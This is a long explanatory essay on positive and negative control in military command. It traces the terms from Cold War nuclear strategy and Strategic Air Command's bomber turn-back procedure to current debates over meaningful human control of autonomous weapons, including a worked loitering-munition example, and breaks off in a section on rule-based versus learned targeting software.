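# Positive and negative control as a framework for human command over autonomous weapons

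## What do positive and negative control mean, and where do the terms come from?

Positive control and negative control are two requirements that armed forces place on the command of their weapons. Positive control ensures that forces carry out authoritative instructions, including instructions to stop. Negative control prevents weapons from being used without authorisation from someone entitled to give it. People studying nuclear strategy were already using both terms in the 1980s for bombs and missiles with human crews. In 2016 Heather Roff, a specialist in autonomous weapons, applied them to weapons that pick their own targets.

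Both terms concern who decides, not whether the decision is wise or lawful. A force that promptly executes a foolish order, and does nothing without an order, fully meets both requirements. Neither term means physical control. In *Magnifying human confusion*, an essay published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff points out that nobody has ever had physical control of a weapon after releasing it, whether a sling stone or a nuclear missile.

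### The definitions

Command and control is the military term for the people, procedures and equipment through which a commander directs forces. It includes the radio, the officer who reads the message, the code she checks it against, and the standing rules for what she does if no message comes. When the forces include machines that act by themselves, it also includes the software that turns an order into behaviour.

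An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, selects and engages (attacks) targets without further human action. Hughes (2020), in a doctoral thesis on the law of such weapons, uses almost the same definition. Roff gives the example of a combat aircraft that flies to a set of coordinates, assesses the threats there with its own computers, chooses a munition, fires an air-to-air missile and flies home. In her view, the autonomous weapon is the aircraft together with its sensors, software, communications and munitions, not just the missile. An order to such a weapon is therefore an order to the whole system, and it can fail in any part.

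An authoritative instruction is an order from someone entitled to give it, in a form that the receiver can verify. An order can meet one of these conditions without the other. A genuine order may arrive too garbled for the crew to verify. If a forged order carries all the correct codes, a crew that obeys it has followed its procedures but used a weapon without authority.

Positive control fails when a weapon does not carry out a valid order. For example, a commander orders an armed drone to attack an enemy radar, but the message never reaches the drone and it stays on the runway. Negative control fails when a weapon attacks without an order from anyone entitled to give one, as when a software fault sends an idle drone to bomb a lorry.

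Orders to stop are harder to classify. If a commander sends a drone to attack, then changes her mind and cannot get the cancellation through, positive control has failed. Negative control has arguably failed too, because she had withdrawn her authority before the bomb fell. The two kinds of control overlap here, and the overlap is large for a weapon that may be on its way for hours before it attacks.

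### The nuclear origin of the pair

Steinbruner (1986), in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, gave a clear early statement of both terms. Steinbruner, who worked at the Brookings Institution, wrote about the burden that nuclear forces place on the people who manage them. He wrote that the dominant aim of those managers in peacetime is to prevent the unauthorised use of even a single weapon. Outside observers had labelled this aim negative control, he wrote, but the label was not standard usage within the military. He did not say who had coined it.

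Negative control alone leaves a force exposed, because if weapons do nothing without an order from the centre, an enemy can win by destroying the centre. Steinbruner thought this quite feasible. Estimates of the share of either superpower's arsenal needed to incapacitate the other's command system ran from 1 to 5 per cent, and he judged that 1 per cent would probably be enough. For this reason, all military forces had also adopted a competing aim, positive control, which essentially meant ensuring that authorisation for missions got through and that forces carried out authoritative orders. In a crisis, alert procedures shift a force from its peacetime emphasis on negative control towards positive control. Steinbruner doubted that anyone could plan or direct the whole shift from above, because the procedures were too complex, dispersed and dependent on the immediate circumstances of individual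 weapons commanders.

Steinbruner's examples from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 show how hard it can be to say whether an act was authorised. An American reconnaissance plane entered Soviet airspace although nobody at the top had meant it to, and he calls the incursion unauthorised. The United States also mounted very extensive anti-submarine operations that the executive committee trying to manage the crisis did not know about in advance. These operations fell implicitly under the Navy's rules of engagement, the standing instructions on when and how its forces may act, so the sailors could point to an authority. But it was not one the committee had in mind, and Steinbruner thought the operations were inconsistent with the tight control the committee was exercising elsewhere.

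In Steinbruner's account, the evidence for the two kinds of control also differs, though he does not make this explicit. Strategic forces exercise continuously to make sure that orders get through and that crews carry them out, so a commander can measure positive control, at least in exercises. The main evidence for negative control is that no unauthorised use has occurred. Steinbruner could cite more than twenty years of success in preventing it, but he said this record covered situations that forces normally encounter, and warned that the experience of the 1960s and early 1970s was a poor guide to the fully developed forces of his day.

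### The always/never dilemma

The tension between these demands is now best known as the "always/never dilemma", a name given to it by the political scientist Peter Feaver. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (NC3 means nuclear command, control and communications), credits the idea to Feaver's winter 1992–93 article on command and control in emerging nuclear states. In the wording of War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, the weapons should "always" launch when a legitimate authority orders it and "never" without a legal order. This is a dilemma because measures that serve one demand can harm the other. A coded lock that stops a rogue officer will also stop a loyal one who has not received the code.

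The "always" requirement is extremely demanding for a military. In a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Scott Sagan, a scholar of nuclear accidents, wrote that American political leaders required their commanders to be able to destroy an enormous variety of targets in the Soviet Union at a moment's notice, under every conceivable circumstance, on every day of the year. He concluded that the commands had "been asked to do the impossible". Under a perfect solution, according to Narang, the highest political authority could enable the weapons at the moment of deciding to use them, and nobody could use them at any other time. Communications are too vulnerable for that, so states settle for a balance.

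"Always" corresponds to positive control and "never" to negative control, but the match is inexact because "never" usually includes accidents as well as unauthorised use. If a bomb explodes because its aircraft has crashed, nobody authorised the explosion, but nobody used the bomb either. The US military treats the two problems separately. *DoDD 3150.02* (2013), a Department of Defense directive on the safety and security of nuclear weapons, has one standard for preventing a nuclear yield in an accident and another for preventing deliberate arming or launch. Accidents and unauthorised use are harder to separate for an autonomous weapon. If faulty software selects a target and attacks it, an engineer would call the event an accident, but it is also a use of the weapon that nobody ordered, so negative control has to cover it.

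A current American argument concerns another part of the definition, the authoritative instruction. The president can now order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement, but some critics want to require the agreement of several people. War on the Rocks' *Donald Trump and Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* treats this dispute as part of the always/never problem and opposes the change. Such a rule would work mainly by changing which instructions count as authoritative. Crews must now obey an order from the president alone, but under the rule they would have to refuse it. Launching on that order would then be a failure of negative control rather than a success of positive control, even though the weapon had not changed.

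Writers on nuclear strategy have also used the balance between the two kinds of control to classify states. Governments guard the details of their command systems closely, so scholars mostly infer them from a state's broader nuclear strategy. Scholars call a state's command assertive if it favours negative control and designs its force to "fail safe", so that weapons cut off from the leadership do not fire. They call it delegative if the state favours positive control and designs its force to "fail deadly", so that those who hold the weapons can still use them when the leadership is dead or out of reach.

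Narang used this classification in an earlier book but has since become uneasy with it, because a single label describes a state in peacetime and gives little idea of what will happen in a war. In his reading, Pakistan keeps its weapons dismantled and under tight central control in peacetime but would hand usable weapons to its forces early in a conflict with India, so it would shift from assertive to delegative control. He proposes sorting states by when they hand their forces the ability to use the weapons, since in his view all of them eventually do. The United States did so in peacetime during the Cold War, Pakistan and North Korea would probably do so early in a crisis, and China, from what is publicly known, would wait until very late. He places apartheid South Africa in the middle because it planned to reveal or test a weapon partway through a losing war to compel American help. These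 are hypotheses about secret systems, and Narang presents most of them as such.

Narang uses "positive control" somewhat differently from Steinbruner. He writes of leaders who remove the negative controls and then cede positive control to the users, which makes positive control close to the mere ability to fire. He says that he is tracking ability, regardless of the authority that goes with it. Steinbruner's definition also requires that leaders be able to count on the crew to follow their orders, including an order to hold fire. A state that hands out usable weapons and then loses its radio links has weakened negative control. It has gained positive control in Steinbruner's sense only if it also gave the crews instructions beforehand that they will follow. The difference is large for autonomous weapons, because a machine that can attack without receiving a message from anyone already has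 the ability that Narang tracks.

### The bombers that turned back

The most confusing rival meaning comes from the nuclear forces themselves. Strategic Air Command, the part of the US Air Force that ran its long-range bombers and land-based nuclear missiles, used the name "positive control" for a procedure meant to stop bombers from attacking without an order.

In *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, the U.S. Air Force's chief of staff explained the procedure to his fellow service chiefs. He was worried that the bombers on alert would not take off in time, because early warning was marginal, decisions were slow, and nobody had the authority to launch the force before a decision on war. The procedure let the bombers leave early but made the attack depend on a later message. Before take-off, officers would brief each crew to fly along its war route to a given point and to return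 home from there if it had not received the "go" word. A false alarm would then waste some fuel. On 1 March 1958 he instructed the head of Strategic Air Command to launch the alert force automatically, on these terms, in any defence emergency.

His own name for this was the "Fail Safe" concept. The other name, "Positive Control", appears in Burr's (2010) edited collection of Air Force films for the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. In the autumn of 1958 the Air Force ran a trial called Head Start, in which B-52 bombers from a base in Maine kept up a continuous patrol over Canada and Greenland. Headquarters sent the crews frequent radio messages that needed no answer, and one form of message would have committed them to combat. Burr describes this as consistent with the Command's Positive Control system, under which aircraft on alert stayed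 in their orbits unless they received the code to head for Soviet territory. The Air Force made a film about the same system in 1963–64 to counter the picture of runaway bombers in *Fail-Safe* and *Dr. Strangelove*, but the public never saw it.

In Steinbruner and Roff's terms, the turn-back procedure is negative control. It follows a release rule, under which the weapon attacks only if it receives a confirming order. The opposite is a recall rule, under which the weapon attacks unless it receives a cancelling order. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, a press account of the system, added that headquarters would very probably recall the bombers long before they reached the turning point. Safety did not depend on the recall getting through, because a crew that heard nothing had to go home.

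These accounts do not document why the Air Force called this "positive," but the memorandum contains a likely explanation. The chief of staff wrote that the procedure gave "positive assurance" that the force would not continue to its targets without specific instruction. "Positive" there means definite, and it may also have suggested that an attack required an affirmative act.

The memorandum's only measurement concerns the other kind of control, getting the force to attack when ordered. In tests over the preceding months, the Air Force had passed the "go" word to 95 per cent of the aircraft. At that rate, one bomber in twenty would have turned for home in a war its commanders had ordered it to fight, because positive control required bombers to turn back unless they received the word. The chief of staff expected better radios and procedures to bring the figure close to 100 per cent. He also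 wrote that the force could launch on a false alarm "without the slightest risk", but he gave no test result for whether the bombers would turn back.

That claim was too strong, because the rule was a briefing and depended on the crews keeping to it. Burr notes that the later film glossed over how far bomber crews could make nuclear decisions on their own. He cites the memoir of a B-52 pilot, Don Clawson, who recalled that the aircraft had no electronic interlock to stop the crew from arming and dropping the weapons. Looking back, Clawson was amazed at how completely the system had relied on the crews' integrity. Crews did have to authenticate an attack order and act together before they could release a weapon, which made it harder for one person to start a war but would not have stopped a crew that agreed to do it.

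Present-day analysts of the American nuclear forces use the same phrase for the opposite requirement. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01 Nuclear Weapon System Operational Testing* (2026) takes positive control to mean that nuclear weapons always can be used, which is Steinbruner's sense. The analysis concerns an instruction from US Strategic Command that puts a number on this: the probability that crews will receive a valid launch message and perform every action needed to commit a weapon when directed. That probability is a product of two others,

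P(weapon committed) = P(message received) × P(all actions performed, given that it was received).

The 1958 figure of 95 per cent covers only the first factor. If, for illustration, the crews who got the message had completed their tasks 95 per cent of the time, the overall success rate would have been about 90 per cent.

### What official American texts define

Positive control has a different meaning in airspace control, where it means that a controller with the means and authority to do so identifies, tracks and directs aircraft, usually by radar and radio. The US Department of Defense's dictionary of military terms defines positive control in this sense. It also defines command and control, but does not appear to have an entry for negative control. The airspace meaning can mislead readers when the aircraft is an armed drone, because an airspace controller may be able to see the drone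 on a screen and steer it clear of other traffic while its commander has no dependable way to call off its attack.

The US Department of Defense has an official term, "use control", that covers both positive and negative control of nuclear weapons. Its *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a manual on nuclear weapon safety, defines the term as the positive measures that allow authorised use and that prevent or delay unauthorised use. These measures include design features of the weapon, operating procedures, security and safety rules. "Positive" describes all of them, including the preventive ones, as it did for the bombers. A "positive measure" in an American nuclear document may therefore be a form of negative control.

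This makes Roff's account of the source of her definitions a little puzzling. She writes that the duties of human commanders follow "existing U.S. military doctrine" on positive and negative control, and she puts both definitions in quotation marks: the "assurance that authoritative instructions to military missions be carried out", and "the prevention of any unauthorized use". She names no document in the essay. Searches have found no doctrinal publication that contains her wording, though this is far from proof that none exists.

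Steinbruner's chapter is the closest match to Roff's phrasing. He too writes of authoritative orders that "will be carried out", mentions military missions in the same sentence, and describes negative control as preventing "any unauthorized use". The similarity suggests a shared source, and perhaps that Roff's phrasing derives from his, but it proves neither. If her phrasing does go back to him, it began with a civilian scholar who specifically said that soldiers did not talk about negative control, though doctrine may have adopted the term in the thirty years between his chapter and her paper.

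## How did the two terms come to be applied to autonomous weapons?

Roff brought positive and negative control into the debate on autonomous weapons to settle a dispute over wording. By 2016, many governments and campaigners broadly agreed that people had to keep some role in the use of force, but they disagreed about what to call it. Campaigners and some states called it "meaningful human control", while the United States called it "appropriate levels of human judgment". Roff argued that the two standards require nearly the same thing, and she used the nuclear terms to support her argument.

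### Meaningful control or appropriate judgment

Richard Moyes, who runs the British disarmament group Article 36, coined "meaningful human control" in 2013 and wanted it to apply to individual attacks. According to Roff's 2024 essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, his first version required adequate information about the context, a positive action by a human operator, and accountability for the people who planned and carried out the attack. He did not say how much of each would be enough. Roff writes that Moyes privately called the phrase a "political concept", meant to get states to a negotiating table. *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016), a background paper Moyes wrote for Article 36, makes a similar point publicly, presenting the phrase as a way to structure a debate rather than as its conclusion.

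Moyes's first premise was that people broadly regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. His second was that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts her to, without understanding what she is doing, does not have control in any substantial sense. "Meaningful" marks a threshold somewhere above the control that person has. Moyes preferred it to "appropriate", which he thought tied the standard too closely to context, but he cared less about the adjective than about getting states to spell out what the required control involves.

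American policy avoids the word "control". According to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), American officials find it misleading and too restrictive, so under their directive, weapons should be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not specify what level is appropriate. The American delegation to a United Nations expert group defended the choice of words by arguing that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little or no judgment, if she only pressed a button by reflex to approve strikes the machine recommended. It added that people can also exercise judgment through automation.

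Moyes used the example of a person pressing a button to argue that control has to be meaningful, while the Americans used it to argue that control is the wrong requirement. Both agreed that having someone press a button is not sufficient. They differ mainly over when people must exercise judgment. The American formula allows them to do much of it while they design the weapon and set its rules, long before any attack.

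### The three levels of Roff and Moyes

Roff and Moyes began working together in 2014. Their main joint statement was a briefing paper for diplomats at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. There Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, listed four elements of control:

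- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context;
- timely human action, with a potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

They then placed human control at three levels. The *ante bellum* level, before hostilities, covers design, development, acquisition and training. At the *in bello* level, during hostilities, a commander weighs what she expects a weapon to do in a particular place against the risk of unwanted outcomes. The *post bellum* level covers accountability after the event. Each level depends on the others. If engineers never test which civilian vehicles a weapon mistakes for tanks, the commander cannot predict what it will hit, and an inquiry will struggle to determine whether she or the engineers were at fault.

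The middle level is the demanding part of the paper. International humanitarian law, the law on the conduct of war, attaches many of its duties to "attacks". Roff and Moyes inferred from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions that people must take precautions attack by attack. They held that people must do this at the tactical level, so a general order from a higher headquarters would not be enough. A machine therefore may not move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to. Moyes explained in his own paper that if people judged only the legality of a large operation as a whole, they could approve one that contained many unlawful actions.

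Neither of them could say precisely where one attack ends and another begins, though they accepted that an attack can include several strikes on several targets. Moyes described a weapon that hits the individual vehicles of a fighting group. This might be reasonable in a bounded area the commander knows about. If the same vehicles are spread over a wider area that she knows less about, her legal assessment becomes unreasonable at some point. He conceded that the law alone does not determine where that point is.

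### Roff's argument that the standards converge

In December 2016 Roff published a second briefing paper, "Meaningful Human Control or Appropriate Human Judgment? The Necessary Limits on Autonomous Weapons", for a review conference of the same treaty. Canada's Department of National Defence supported the work, and Canada hosted a side event at the conference, at which she and Moyes spoke, according to Roff and Moyes's project slides (2017), *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*. This account of the paper's argument is based on Roff's 2024 summary and a notice that Article 36 published when the paper came out.

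Roff began by asking who bears legal duties. The US Law of War Manual assigns the duties of distinction (attacking only military targets) and proportionality (not causing civilian harm excessive for the military gain) to people, not weapons, because inanimate objects cannot have obligations. Supporters of meaningful human control hold the same view. In Moyes's example, a machine that fires at the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle is running a process that a commander anticipated when she judged the attack lawful, and is not itself applying the law. This is the strongest step in the argument, and hardly anyone in the dispute rejects it.

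She then says that these duties are both positive and negative. They oblige commanders to do some things and to refrain from or prevent others. Her essay does not list these duties, but Article 57 gives examples. Commanders must verify the target and choose their means with care, and in certain circumstances they must refrain from an attack or cancel it.

Roff then matched the two sets of duties with positive and negative control, but with little argument, writing only that the obligations "tracked with" American doctrine on the two kinds of control. If this means that the duties are equivalent to the control requirements, the claim is wrong, because a force that faithfully carries out an unlawful order can still meet both requirements.

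The match works better if the two kinds of control are means of fulfilling the duties. Suppose a commander has verified that a radar station is a military target, and she sends an armed drone to destroy it. Her verification protects civilians only if the drone attacks that station, which requires positive control, and attacks nothing she has not approved, which requires negative control. If she then learns that a school bus has parked beside the radar, she can fulfil her duty to cancel only if the order reaches the drone and the drone carries it out. On this view, both kinds of control are necessary for lawful command, though not sufficient. Miller (2020), as reported in *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), similarly starts with the commander's duty to prevent and suppress violations by her forces, and defines meaningful human control as whatever control she needs to meet that duty.

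Roff concluded that the two standards are "essentially saying the same thing". Some later evidence supports her. A post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), compared the specifications behind the rival labels and found many parallels. The United Nations expert group has since adopted the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which combines them. Wood, who reports this change in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026), suspects that some states had come to find the older phrase too politicised. The new wording is therefore weak evidence of agreement, since diplomats can also combine two phrases to avoid settling a disagreement.

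Human Rights Watch, which coordinates a campaign for a treaty against these weapons, would reject the conclusion. Its *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) calls "control" the broader term because it covers both human reasoning and the actions that ensure human intention is followed. An officer who chooses a target carefully and then loses contact with her drone has exercised judgment but cannot control what happens if the situation changes. On this view, the word "judgment" leaves out much of what positive control provides. Roff has a partial answer because, as Wood notes, American policy also requires clear procedures for operators to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions.

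The 2016 notice and the 2024 essay give rather different impressions of Roff's paper. Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016) emphasizes restriction. On its account, commanders can make the judgments the law requires only if there are "serious limitations" on deployment, and weapons capable of learning are unacceptable because commanders would have serious difficulty knowing their likely effects. Roff's 2024 essay is mostly about reconciliation, and she suggests that an autonomous combat aircraft could be completely permissible under either standard. The two accounts are compatible. Article 36 was campaigning against such weapons and had reason to stress the limits, whereas Roff, eight years later, was annoyed with what campaigners had made of the concept.

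### Control as processes and rules

Roff's annoyance was mainly about physical control. She maintains that meaningful human control always meant processes and rules that people make and run, not physical control of the weapon. She therefore dislikes the term "loop". A human is "in the loop" if she takes part directly in the weapon's decisions and "on the loop" if she can override them, while a weapon is "off the loop" if nobody can guide or override it after launch. Roff thinks these terms lead people to treat pulling a trigger as the essence of control. They may then prefer an unguided mortar to a more accurate weapon because there "was a human somewhere", even if the mortar does more harm. She does not claim that autonomy makes weapons accurate, and a bomb can be both autonomous and unguided.

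Roff moves from the two kinds of control to authorisation because, if control consists of rules, it matters who is entitled to make them and to delegate tasks. Nobody can prevent unauthorised use without first knowing what is authorised. In a chain of command, a person with authority to use force usually also has some authority to delegate parts of the job. A colonel may be entitled to destroy the air defences in her sector and to tell a captain to choose which radar to hit first, but this doesn't settle whether she may leave that choice to a machine. Roff calls permissible delegation "the rub" for autonomous weapons, and she thinks arguments about technical feasibility and human dignity often obscure it. She defers the question of its limits.

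Other writers have gone further and proposed dropping the word "control". *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) argues that the word conflicts with autonomy even among people, since a commander who delegates to subordinates expects them to act on their own. An earlier work with nearly the same title, *Meaningful human command* (2023), proposes "advance control directives" to keep people morally and legally responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Both proposals fit Roff's conception of control better than the word itself does.

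The April 2016 briefing paper mostly supports Roff's history. She and Moyes did not ask for a human to pull the trigger. They allowed that a timely intervention might come from "another system, process, or human", and that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days. But their rule against moving from one attack to the next without a human order is hard to reconcile with the aircraft in her later essay. If that aircraft finds one missile battery at its destination and destroys it, the order that sent it there may be enough. If it finds three batteries far apart, it may need two more orders, and someone must be in contact with it to give them. By 2024 Roff put less emphasis on assessing each attack separately. She wrote that the level of analysis does not necessarily matter in a legal review if a weapon can be used discriminately and meets the other legal tests.

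Roff distinguishes between rules and physical control, but a rule can require a person to watch the weapon and be ready to stop it. Her distinction therefore does not settle whether the rules should require live supervision. Most of her critics disagree with one another on this question.

### Whether someone must be able to intervene

In a working paper for the expert group, the ICRC (2019) called human supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate the weapon "absolute minimum requirements". Supervision is meant to catch what the user could not foresee, since the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will attack, or where and when. The ICRC held that this uncertainty grows with the complexity of the surroundings and with the weapon's freedom of action in time and space.

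The ICRC accepts that law binds people, and it relies heavily on rules that people set beforehand. The treaty the ICRC (2026) wants would limit the types of target, the duration, scale and area of operation, and the situations of use. It would also require effective supervision and timely intervention and deactivation, or "where necessary, self-destruction or self-neutralization". That last provision lets a machine stop itself when nobody else can. But the ICRC would reject Roff's conclusion, because a standard that lets people exercise their judgment through automation, with nobody watching, requires less than the ICRC's minimum.

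Human Rights Watch takes a similar position, though its 2020 report is less strict about intervention after activation. The report lists the ability to intervene among several technological features that can promote control, and says that no single component is sufficient. Human Rights Watch objects more fundamentally to the idea that rules set in advance can supply human judgment during an attack. Its *Killer robots and the concept of meaningful human control* (2016), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), bases this objection on "prudential judgment", the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to particular situations. If that ability cannot be put into software, a person who set the rules last week has not judged today's situation. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* makes the objection most directly, saying that human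 input in earlier phases cannot substitute for control in use.

None of this commits these critics to physical control, so Roff's point about slings and missiles does not answer them. A better reply is that requiring live supervision means keeping a communication link with the weapon. Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, an article in favour of a ban, explains that militaries want autonomy partly because it removes this link, which an enemy can disrupt or capture, which can give away the weapon's position, and which always adds some delay.

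Wood, who is at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that requiring human involvement during each attack amounts to a "ban in disguise", because an autonomous weapon can by definition attack without it. The requirement would also rule out anti-missile systems that militaries have used for decades and that few people object to. He proposes control through limits set in advance instead. He borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon executes them. In his view, meaningful control depends on the policy loop.

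Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises targets by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it over farmland only at night, when farmers are very unlikely to be out. She can also set physical limits. A weapon with a range of five miles will not attack a city fifty miles away, and one programmed to switch itself off after an hour will do so unless it malfunctions. Wood concludes that people can meaningfully control a weapon even while it is entirely beyond their reach. He assumes that its users act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that learn in the field. Article 36 attributed a similar exclusion to Roff in 2016.

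Wood would accept Roff's starting point, since he denies that weapons make decisions, and he shares her view that control can consist of rules. He would reject the attack-by-attack requirement in her earlier work with Moyes, and he lists their paper among those whose requirements amount to a ban. That judgment seems too harsh, because their text allows an attack to include several targets, and Wood himself relies on a legal commentary under which an "attack" can be a larger concerted effort. Under their rule, an unreachable weapon could still carry out one attack but could not begin a second.

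Orders to stop are the harder problem for Wood. A weapon beyond reach can still follow its launch instructions, and good limits make it less likely to hit something nobody approved. But if a school bus arrives after launch, no one can cancel the attack. If a commander's legal duties always require positive control over stop orders, Wood has to reject Roff's match between those duties and the two kinds of control. He answers that long-range artillery and fire-and-forget missiles can't be called off after firing either, and armies use them lawfully. This argument is persuasive for a weapon that strikes within minutes, but much less so for one that searches for hours. Wood grants that precautions must increase with the time and distance between release and impact. Moyes wrote only that some capacity to intervene "may be necessary" for a system that operates over a longer period. The two disagree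 less than the phrase "ban in disguise" suggests, and much of their disagreement is about how long a weapon may run on old information.

### The complaint about "meaningful"

In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, an opinion piece for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Holland Michel (2026) argues for dropping "meaningful" because states have fought over the word for so long that it has lost most of its meaning. Supporters of a total ban take it to imply a hand on the trigger, while others think an engineer who codes part of the targeting software years earlier has already exercised some of the control. Roff also complained, in 2024, that the standards for "meaningful" kept shifting, but she blamed people who misread the concept rather than the word itself.

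He also finds the concept too passive, because an operator can have every procedure and a working off-switch and never think about using either. He proposes "mindful" human control, in which the user is present, conscious and undistracted, and decides by deliberate judgment. His objection is to Roff's account of control as processes and rules, but it also applies to positive and negative control, because a force could carry out every order and prevent every unauthorised shot while the officer giving the orders approved whatever recommendation appeared on the screen.

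It is less clear that "mindful" would work better. Holland Michel calls it a measurable standard but does not say how to measure it. He also writes that a mindful act cannot be rushed. A crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile would struggle to meet that standard, unless the deliberation that counts is their decision to switch the system on. His most practical suggestion is a weapon interface that makes users check other sources for signs of civilians near a target before they can approve an autonomous attack. Roff could readily accept this suggestion because it is a rule.

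## What does positive control require of an autonomous weapon?

Armies have long checked that subordinates both receive and understand their orders. The military historian Martin van Creveld included both checks in a 1985 list of the functions of command. In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt adapts that list to autonomous weapons. A colonel can ask a captain to explain an order back to her, and the captain can query anything that seems odd. Neither is possible with a munition, so Devitt moves the check on understanding to simulations before the mission. Much of the positive control of an autonomous weapon depends on this kind of preparation, because once the weapon is in the air, it is too late to find out how its software responds to an order.

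### From intent to effect

In a hypothetical mission, aircraft will cross a stretch of enemy territory before dawn, and mobile radars there could guide missiles against them. The commander wants to protect them with twelve loitering munitions, small uncrewed aircraft that circle over an area until they detect a target and then dive into it. The munitions are to attack mobile radars in a 10 km by 10 km area between 02:00 and 04:00.

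Her intent is to keep the radars from working while the aircraft pass, not necessarily to destroy them. If the enemy crews switch their radars off when they hear the munitions overhead, she has what she wanted, but the munitions will keep searching. A staff officer then writes the order and can easily leave out something a human reader would supply. For example, an artillery crew would probably guess that "mobile radars" excludes the weather radar on a trailer at a civilian airfield, but a munition will attack it unless someone has encoded the exception.

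Next, an operator turns the order into a machine-readable mission file, with the coordinates of the area's corners, a start and end time, and a target class from the munition's library. If he confuses local time with universal time, the munitions may arrive hours after the aircraft. If the library's class is broader than the phrase in the order, the munitions will attack vehicles the commander did not have in mind, even though the file passes every technical check.

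The operator sends the mission by cable before launch or by radio afterwards. Jamming can block the radio transmission, or a correction may reach eleven munitions while the twelfth keeps the old version. Each munition's software then verifies that the mission is complete and comes from someone authorized to send it. This check supports negative control by rejecting forged orders, but it can undermine positive control if a munition with an expired key rejects a genuine order.

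To execute the order, a munition must reach the area, search it, recognise a radar and dive. It may search the wrong valley because the enemy is jamming satellite navigation, run out of fuel at 03:00, or misclassify a radar as a crane lorry. The commander needs a report of what happened, because without one she may send her pilots towards a working radar. A munition cannot send a report after it explodes, so it must transmit its last pictures before impact, or another aircraft must inspect the target.

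Suppose she learns at 03:10 that a ceasefire will begin at 03:30. A cancellation has to pass through the same steps in much less time. A munition that dives at 50 metres a second from 1,000 metres away will hit in 20 seconds, and she can stop it only if

time to decide + time to send and verify + time to turn away < time to impact.

Designers decide separately what a munition does if no message can reach it. The table lists what the software, the platform, doctrine and the command system must supply at each step.

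| Step | Software | Platform | Doctrine | Command system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Planning tools that show what the munition can recognise | Known range, endurance and sensor limits | A duty to state the purpose as well as the task | A commander with authority over the area |
| Written order | Templates for target, area, time and exceptions | A list of the target types it can detect | Terms that mean the same to staff and engineers | A named author and a record of versions |
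| Machine-readable mission | A display of the mission as a map, a clock and target pictures | Memory for maps and target data | A second person who compares mission and order | Current maps and lists of protected sites |
| Transmission | Error correction and version numbers | A radio or cable port that resists jamming | A deadline and an alternative channel | A network with spare routes |
| Verification | Checks on the sender and on completeness | An accurate clock and secure storage for keys | A procedure for orders that fail the check | Valid keys for every munition |
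| Execution | Navigation and recognition that work in this setting | Adequate fuel, sensors and warhead | Conditions under which commanders may use the weapon | Up-to-date information on civilians and friendly forces |
| Report | A log of what the munition detected | A link that lasts until impact | A rule on who assesses the damage | Staff and sensors to confirm the result |
| Change or cancellation | An abort function that works until a stated moment | A receiver that stays on during the attack | Named people who may cancel | Someone on duty with a fast route to every munition |

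### The weakest step

Suppose that each munition receives its order with probability 0.99, verifies it with probability 0.99, carries a correctly encoded mission with probability 0.97, and correctly recognises what it finds with probability 0.90. These figures are invented too. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that a munition executes the order as the commander meant it is

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.90 ≈ 0.86.

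On average, about ten of the twelve munitions will do what she wanted, but the chance that all twelve will is only about 15 per cent.

Recognition has the largest effect on the result. Perfect radios and verification would raise the figure from 86 to 87 per cent, perfect encoding alone would raise it to 88, and perfect recognition would raise it to 95. Without better recognition, other improvements cannot raise it above 90. A commander who measured only whether orders got through, as the US Air Force did with its bombers in 1958, would see 99 per cent and miss most of the problem.

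It is optimistic to assume that the munitions' errors are independent. If the operator prepares one mission file and loads it into all twelve munitions, an encoding error spoils the whole attack. The average stays the same, but the chance that no munition does what the commander meant is now 3 per cent, compared with less than one in ten billion if errors are independent. Sending more munitions compensates for a faulty radio, but not for a mistake that they all share. Target recognition has the same weakness because all twelve carry the same software. If the enemy has draped the radars in a new kind of netting, every munition may fly past them.

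The 10 per cent of recognition failures also includes two kinds of error. If a munition flies past a radar, it has failed to carry out the order, so only positive control has failed. If it attacks a bread van instead, negative control has failed too, because nobody authorised that target.

In her essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff writes that technical measures can reduce uncertainty about a weapon's effects but can offer only probabilities. She defines positive control as an "assurance", so testing a weapon against her definition requires a minimum probability, which she does not propose. A figure of 86 per cent may be ample for attacking radars if the commander can send a second wave, but it would be alarmingly low for an order to stop.

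### Fixed rules and learned software

The 0.90 for recognition is also the hardest of the four figures to establish, particularly if the software learned from examples. Older weapons mostly follow fixed rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require time for a human decision before autonomous attacks, cites the American air-defence systems Aegis and Patriot. Their code consists of if-then rules, so engineers can trace why a given input produces a given output.

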